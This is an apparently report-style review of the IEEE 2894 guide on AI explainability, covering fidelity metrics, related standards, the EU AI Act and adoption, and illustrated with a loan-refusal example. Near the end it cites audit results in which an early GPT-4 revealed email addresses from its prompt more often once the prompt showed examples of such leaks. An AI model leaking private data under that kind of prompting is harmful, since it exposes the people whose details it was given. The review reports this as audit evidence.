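| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.734 |

If the explainer ranked the inputs correctly, fidelity should fall as more of them are removed. For XGBoost it hardly changes, because the predictions shift by about the same moderate amount no matter how many inputs are removed. An auditor couldn't use these numbers to choose between SHAP and LIME for that model. For the neural network, LIME is far ahead of SHAP with 3 inputs removed but level with it at 82, so the comparison depends on how many inputs the auditor removes.

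Shanklin and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because an explanation like "missed payments" can be read as more than one claim. It might mean that the refusal depended on the missed payments, so removing them should change the score. Or it might mean that they were enough for a refusal, so keeping them and removing everything else should still lead to one. They prove that any one of three measures (the tests of these two claims and the infidelity formula) can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the other two. They don't show how often this happens in practice.

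In their credit example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Past delinquency adds 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method, the family that SHAP belongs to, splits the joint effect and assigns 2 units to each of the first two factors. A letter with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet fixing either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 units, more than fixing either factor the letter names. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

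Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so the test scores both factors as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tester has to choose a measure that suits the purpose of the explanation and defend the choice. This seems right, so a reported fidelity of 0.9 isn't much use without the purpose and the method.

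### Do explanations help people?

There is less recent evidence on this point. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes four criteria for medical AI: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Its case study uses 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion, and covers every criterion except usefulness, which requires users.

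They compared two heatmap methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM. The heatmaps changed noticeably when they altered the radiation dose or rotated the image, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the known position of the lesion much better than Eigen CAM's. That makes them more plausible to a doctor, but not necessarily more faithful. If the model had relied on the wrong part of the breast, a faithful heatmap would have highlighted that part.

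Lago and colleagues rely on earlier experiments for evidence of how explanations affect users, and the results are mixed. In one experiment, people given a complicated visual explanation called a structured attention graph took 140% more time to process it and answer questions. A redesign with interactive arrows cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%. In another, people reading medical images did worse when the computer's marks were deliberately wrong. Other studies found that biased explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy.

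So a bank couldn't assume that a faithful explanation would help its officers. It could test this by putting clerical errors into some old applications, showing the explanations to half the officers, and counting how many errors each group caught.

### Large language models

The guide isn't known to cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots. IEEE (2024) doesn't mention them in its summary of the guide, and neither does the scope of the August 2023 draft, as listed by the standards seller GlobalSpec. The draft came eight months after ChatGPT's release, so the drafters could have added something about them, but Elia and colleagues don't report that they did. Some of the measures would need adapting. A language model that assesses a loan can write a fluent paragraph of reasons, but without the weights needed for the infidelity formula or the ranking needed for the fidelity-robustness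 score. Removal tests transfer more easily. If the model gives missed payments as the reason for a refusal, the bank can delete them from the prompt and run the model again. A second refusal would count against the stated reason, but not conclusively, because the applicant's income alone might have been enough for a refusal.

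## How does the guide compare with other explainability standards, and who uses it?

IEEE 2894 overlaps with at least five other documents on explainability, but there is no public evidence that any of them builds on it. Most academic works that mention the guide only cite it. Elia and colleagues compared it with their own planning template, but they didn't try the guide out on a system.

### Five related documents

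IEEE 7001-2021 sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems. IEEE is still working on P2976, which would set requirements for calling a system explainable, and P3820, which would set out how to evaluate the explainability of fraud detection systems. ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, describes approaches to explainability throughout an AI system's life (ISO/IEC, 2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021.

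| Document | Status | Purpose | Audience | Can a system fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2894 | Published guide | Advice on choosing and assessing explanations | Developers, customers, people affected | No |
| IEEE P2976 | Unfinished standard | Requirements for calling a system explainable | Engineers, scientists, end users | Yes, once finished |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Published standard | Levels of transparency | Five groups, from end users to lawyers | Yes, level by level |
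| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published technical specification | Matching methods to people's objectives | Ten roles, including auditors and authorities | No |
| NIST's four principles | Published report | Principles for judging explanations | Anyone building or judging AI | No |
| IEEE P3820 | Unfinished standard | Methods and indicators for evaluating anti-fraud AI | Designers, developers, testers | Unclear until IEEE publishes it |

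P2976 is the most likely source of a yes-or-no answer on whether a system is explainable, but it is late. In 2021 IEEE SA expected the finished draft to reach RevCom in July 2024, and the project was still open in mid-2026. Its scope has also shrunk. IEEE's earlier project page included an XML schema for describing the requirements in a form that software can read. The scope IEEE SA has listed since November 2025 omits the schema, and the new title no longer mentions interoperability. The standard would still separate partially explainable systems from fully or strongly explainable ones. The loan scorecard looks like a candidate for the higher class and a neural network with SHAP for the lower one, but that depends on requirements IEEE hasn't published.

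P3820, IEEE's *Standard for Explainability Capability Evaluation of Anti-Fraud Artificial intelligence (AI) Systems*, was also still in progress in July 2026. IEEE authorised it on 29 June 2023, the same day as the modified P2894. Its scope covers evaluation methods, indicators and procedures, so it should give testers more precise instructions than the guide does. Fraud detection also raises a problem that loans mostly don't. If a bank tells a customer which pattern made it block a payment, fraudsters can learn what to avoid. A good standard for this field would probably need separate tests for what investigators see and what customers see, but the published scope doesn't mention either group.

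### Levels, principles and reasons

IEEE 7001 is finished, so an assessor can use it now. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, describe its five groups as end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale. The one for end users is roughly:

- **0:** no transparency
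- **1:** general information about how the system works
- **2:** the same information in an interactive form
- **3:** answers to "why?" questions about specific cases
- **4:** answers to "what if?" questions
- **5:** continuous explanation that adapts to the user

Level 4 calls for the kind of answer the refused applicant would get if the bank let her type in a different income and see the result. With 50,000 instead of 30,000, she would gain 4 points, reach 58.5 and pass.

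The scale covers which questions a system can answer, but not whether its answers are correct. Winikoff and colleagues found that the standard's own example, an assessment of a medical diagnosis system, doesn't address whether an explanation matches the system's actual reasons. Their scoresheet adds that question. They filled it in for six systems, including ChatGPT, which they had asked for travel recommendations. ChatGPT offered many kinds of explanation, but when they asked why it hadn't recommended a particular gelato café, it listed reasons to go there. They found no information on whether any measures ensured that its explanations matched its actual reasons.

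The fidelity measures in IEEE 2894 address this weakness. A bank could use IEEE 7001 to decide which questions its system should answer, and IEEE 2894 to plan how to check the answers.

NIST's principles are less technical than either document. As *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G* (2021) summarises them, the first three are that a system can give reasons for its outcomes, that the intended audience can understand those reasons, and that the reasons are accurate. These three overlap with what the guide reportedly covers. The fourth is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. Nothing in Elia and colleagues' account of the guide corresponds to this principle. It would matter to a self-employed applicant if the bank had trained its model only on people with salaries, because the model would have no good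 basis for her score, even if the explanation of that score were perfectly faithful.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 is the document most similar to the guide, and it appears to be more thorough. It discusses the objectives of ten kinds of stakeholder, whereas Elia and colleagues mention only three roles in the guide. It also gives guidance for all eight stages of the ISO/IEC life cycle, while the guide covers three. The March 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) has an annex on ways explanations can go wrong, with headings for confirmation bias, excessive persuasion, privacy and information overload.

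The two documents may disagree about what counts as a good explanation. ISO/IEC distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, from a justification, which is enough to support the decision even if it played no part in it. Either counts as an explanation if it is put in a form people can understand. Suppose a different model had refused the applicant because of her postcode, but the bank's written policy would also have allowed it to refuse her for two missed payments. A letter citing only the missed payments would be a justification, and so an explanation in the ISO/IEC sense. It would do badly on a fidelity test, because removing the missed payments wouldn't change the model's score.

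ISO/IEC is this permissive because an end user often needs an explanation she can understand and act on, and the specification lets explanations put this ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That is sensible when there are several true reasons and the bank picks the one she can change. It is much less sensible in the postcode case, where she could clear up her payment record and be refused again. The specification also defines "behavioural accuracy", which compares the outcomes an explanation leads to with the system's actual decisions. The misleading letter would pass that comparison for this applicant, because its explanation leads to a refusal and the system did refuse her. An auditor would have to check other applicants with two missed payments and better postcodes to catch it.

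None of the five documents appears to rely on the guide. NIST's report and IEEE 7001 came out too early to use its final text. TS 6254 lists only one normative reference (a document readers need in order to apply it), the ISO/IEC vocabulary. IEEE's public page for P3820 doesn't mention the guide.

P2976 is the most surprising case, because its submitter left P2894 off a form that asks about other standards or projects with a similar scope. The submitter completed this form, which IEEE requires for new projects, in December 2020, six months after IEEE had authorised P2894. The answer listed NIST's draft principles and an online post from the World Wide Web Consortium. Perhaps the submitter hadn't heard of P2894, or thought a guide was too different from a standard to count.

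### What the guide can do under the EU AI Act

Following the guide could help a company prepare some of the evidence that it complies with the EU AI Act, but doesn't in itself show compliance. The Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud, so the loan example falls under the Act's stricter rules.

Two of those rules most directly concern explanations. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation using it, to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that seriously affect them. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" (quoted in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) and explain the main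 elements of the decision.

The loan letter from the earlier example, "You missed two payments; with none, you would have been approved", covers a main element of the decision but omits the system's role. The bank would have to add that a model scored the application, and whether an officer could overrule the score. A bank using the guide would at least have asked what the applicant needs to know and how to check that the stated reason is the real one. It could keep the results with its other compliance records, but no regulator has to accept them. Elia and colleagues also leave parts of the guide undeveloped, including its advice on having users assess regulatory compliance.

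Companies that want more certainty will look to harmonised European standards. The European Commission requests these from the European standards bodies, and once it has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A joint committee of two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI standards. Elia and colleagues list the ten areas the Commission asked for:

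- risk management
- data quality and governance
- record keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

Explainability isn't a separate area, and would mostly come under transparency and human oversight.

IEEE 2894 can't play this role as it stands. IEEE isn't one of the European standards bodies, and the Commission wants standards that are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". The guide is written around the word "may" and isn't intended to be prescriptive. A European committee could borrow ideas from it, but would have to turn them into requirements. Even ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for managing AI in organisations, doesn't match the Act's objectives and approach, according to a European document that Elia and colleagues quote.

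The harmonised standards will also leave a gap, because the presumption of conformity covers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as Article 13, but not Article 86. A bank could therefore buy a system that meets every harmonised standard and still have to work out for itself what to tell a refused applicant. A voluntary guide can probably help most here, though TS 6254 would be at least as good a place to start, since its introduction describes its methods as a way to comply with regulation. IEEE removed the equivalent clause from its guide's statement of purpose.

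Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and that this creates enough liability risk to deter investment. Their complaint about vague terms is fair, but they cite the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no equivalent of Article 86, so their criticism doesn't address the Act's most specific wording on explanations.

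The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Elia and colleagues say it takes effect in August 2026, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe full application as phased to 2027. Both fit the original text, which applied the rules for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the harmonised standards weren't ready. A bank should therefore take its deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act rather than from either paper.

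### Who has used the guide?

The most detailed use of the guide is still the comparison by Elia and colleagues. Their template divides an AI project into "quality gates", points at which a team records a decision and checks it. For each of the guide's three aspects, three stages and kinds of measure, they named the corresponding part of the template. They concluded that the template aligns with the guide and covers all the relevant processes.

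This is weak evidence for either document. The authors were assessing their own template, and the categories are so broad that most careful plans for an AI project would match them. Some of the matches are also loose. The template has no separate setting for the stakeholder, because the authors say the purpose of the explanation implies it. But one purpose in their list, "informing stakeholders about model decisions", covers both the loan officer and the applicant, who need different things. Each gate has space to describe how to present information to different people, so a careful team could fix this later.

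Elia and colleagues depart from the guide by grouping ante-hoc and post-hoc explanations together, where the guide puts them in different stages. They treat building the model and explaining it as separate processes so that teams can work on them in parallel. This makes sense for SHAP, which one team can set up while another trains the model, but less sense for the loan scorecard, because its points are both the model and the explanation, and changing one changes the other. They acknowledge that the two processes are more closely linked in such cases.

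As far as the paper shows, nobody has tested the arrangement on a real system yet. Elia and colleagues say future work includes trying it on a concrete medical project and turning the template into usable software.

Teodorescu and colleagues mention the guide in one clause, as an earlier example of a framework, but don't draw on it. They define explainability and interpretability themselves and propose a public dashboard on which companies would report how fair their systems are.

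The taxonomy by Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for Eticas, which sells AI audits, is the closest of these works to commercial uptake. It links 70 types of AI risk to 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. They place IEEE 7001 in the same tier as the AI Act because an assessor can check conformity with it. They call IEEE 2894 "advisory", put it in a lower tier, and link it only to the broad category of transparency and explainability.

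The paper also gives an example of how an audit would assess a different risk. It uses published results for an early version of GPT-4, which revealed email addresses from its prompt in 0% of trials at first, in 51% after the prompt included one example of such a leak, and in 84% after three examples. These rates received an E, the worst grade on the authors' scale. The authors have defined assessments of this kind in five areas, but not for explainability. An auditor can therefore see from the taxonomy that the guide is relevant to explanations, but gets no test or grade based on it.

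Some related papers don't mention the guide. Winikoff and colleagues compare their scoresheet with IEEE 7001 but not with IEEE 2894, which was published nine months before their paper. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes IEEE's unfinished P2976 in its table of existing explainability standards and calls it foundational, but leaves out the published guide. The 2021 survey of 6G networks did describe P2894, but only from the project's early outline.

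None of these works names a company, regulator or certifier that has adopted the guide. This is weak evidence about how many people use it, because a company can follow a voluntary guide without telling anyone, and the guide has no conformance criteria, so there are no certificates to count. Drafters of company policies and tender documents could also have borrowed from it without any research paper mentioning it.

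Direct criticism of IEEE 2894 is missing too. Winikoff and colleagues argue that existing standards are too high-level to specify what a system must explain, but their examples are IEEE 7001 and two European ethics documents. The same criticism would probably apply to IEEE 2894, at least to the parts that Elia and colleagues describe. Nobody has made it, perhaps partly because researchers have to buy the guide or get it through a library before they can assess it.

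### What an implementer would still need

A team that follows the guide still has to build the software. For that step, *X-SYS* (2026) proposes a reference architecture for interactive explanation systems, meaning a general design that engineers adapt to their own case. Its sources include Roy Fielding's dissertation on the architecture of network-based software and a review of design principles for explanation interfaces.

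Making explanations interactive adds a lot of work. The bank can do the single calculation needed for a letter overnight. But when an officer asks follow-up questions, the system must rerun the model on the right data within seconds and show the answer so that it makes sense next to the previous one.

It also needs the model that made the decision. Suppose the bank refused the applicant in December and retrained its model in January, and the only change was that the new model subtracts 2 points per missed payment instead of 3. In February she proves that one of her two missed payments was a clerical error, and the officer asks the system whether correcting it would have changed the decision. The new model scores her 56.5 with two missed payments and 58.5 with one, so the error seems to have made the difference. But the December model would have scored her 57.5 with one, which is still a refusal.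 Unless the bank has kept the old model, along with the data and averages behind the original explanation, the officer will wrongly tell her that she was refused because of the error.

To prevent this, an engineer has to decide how long to store each version of the model, how to link every letter to the version that produced it, and who may run old versions on a customer's data. Elia and colleagues don't mention any of these decisions in their account of the guide.
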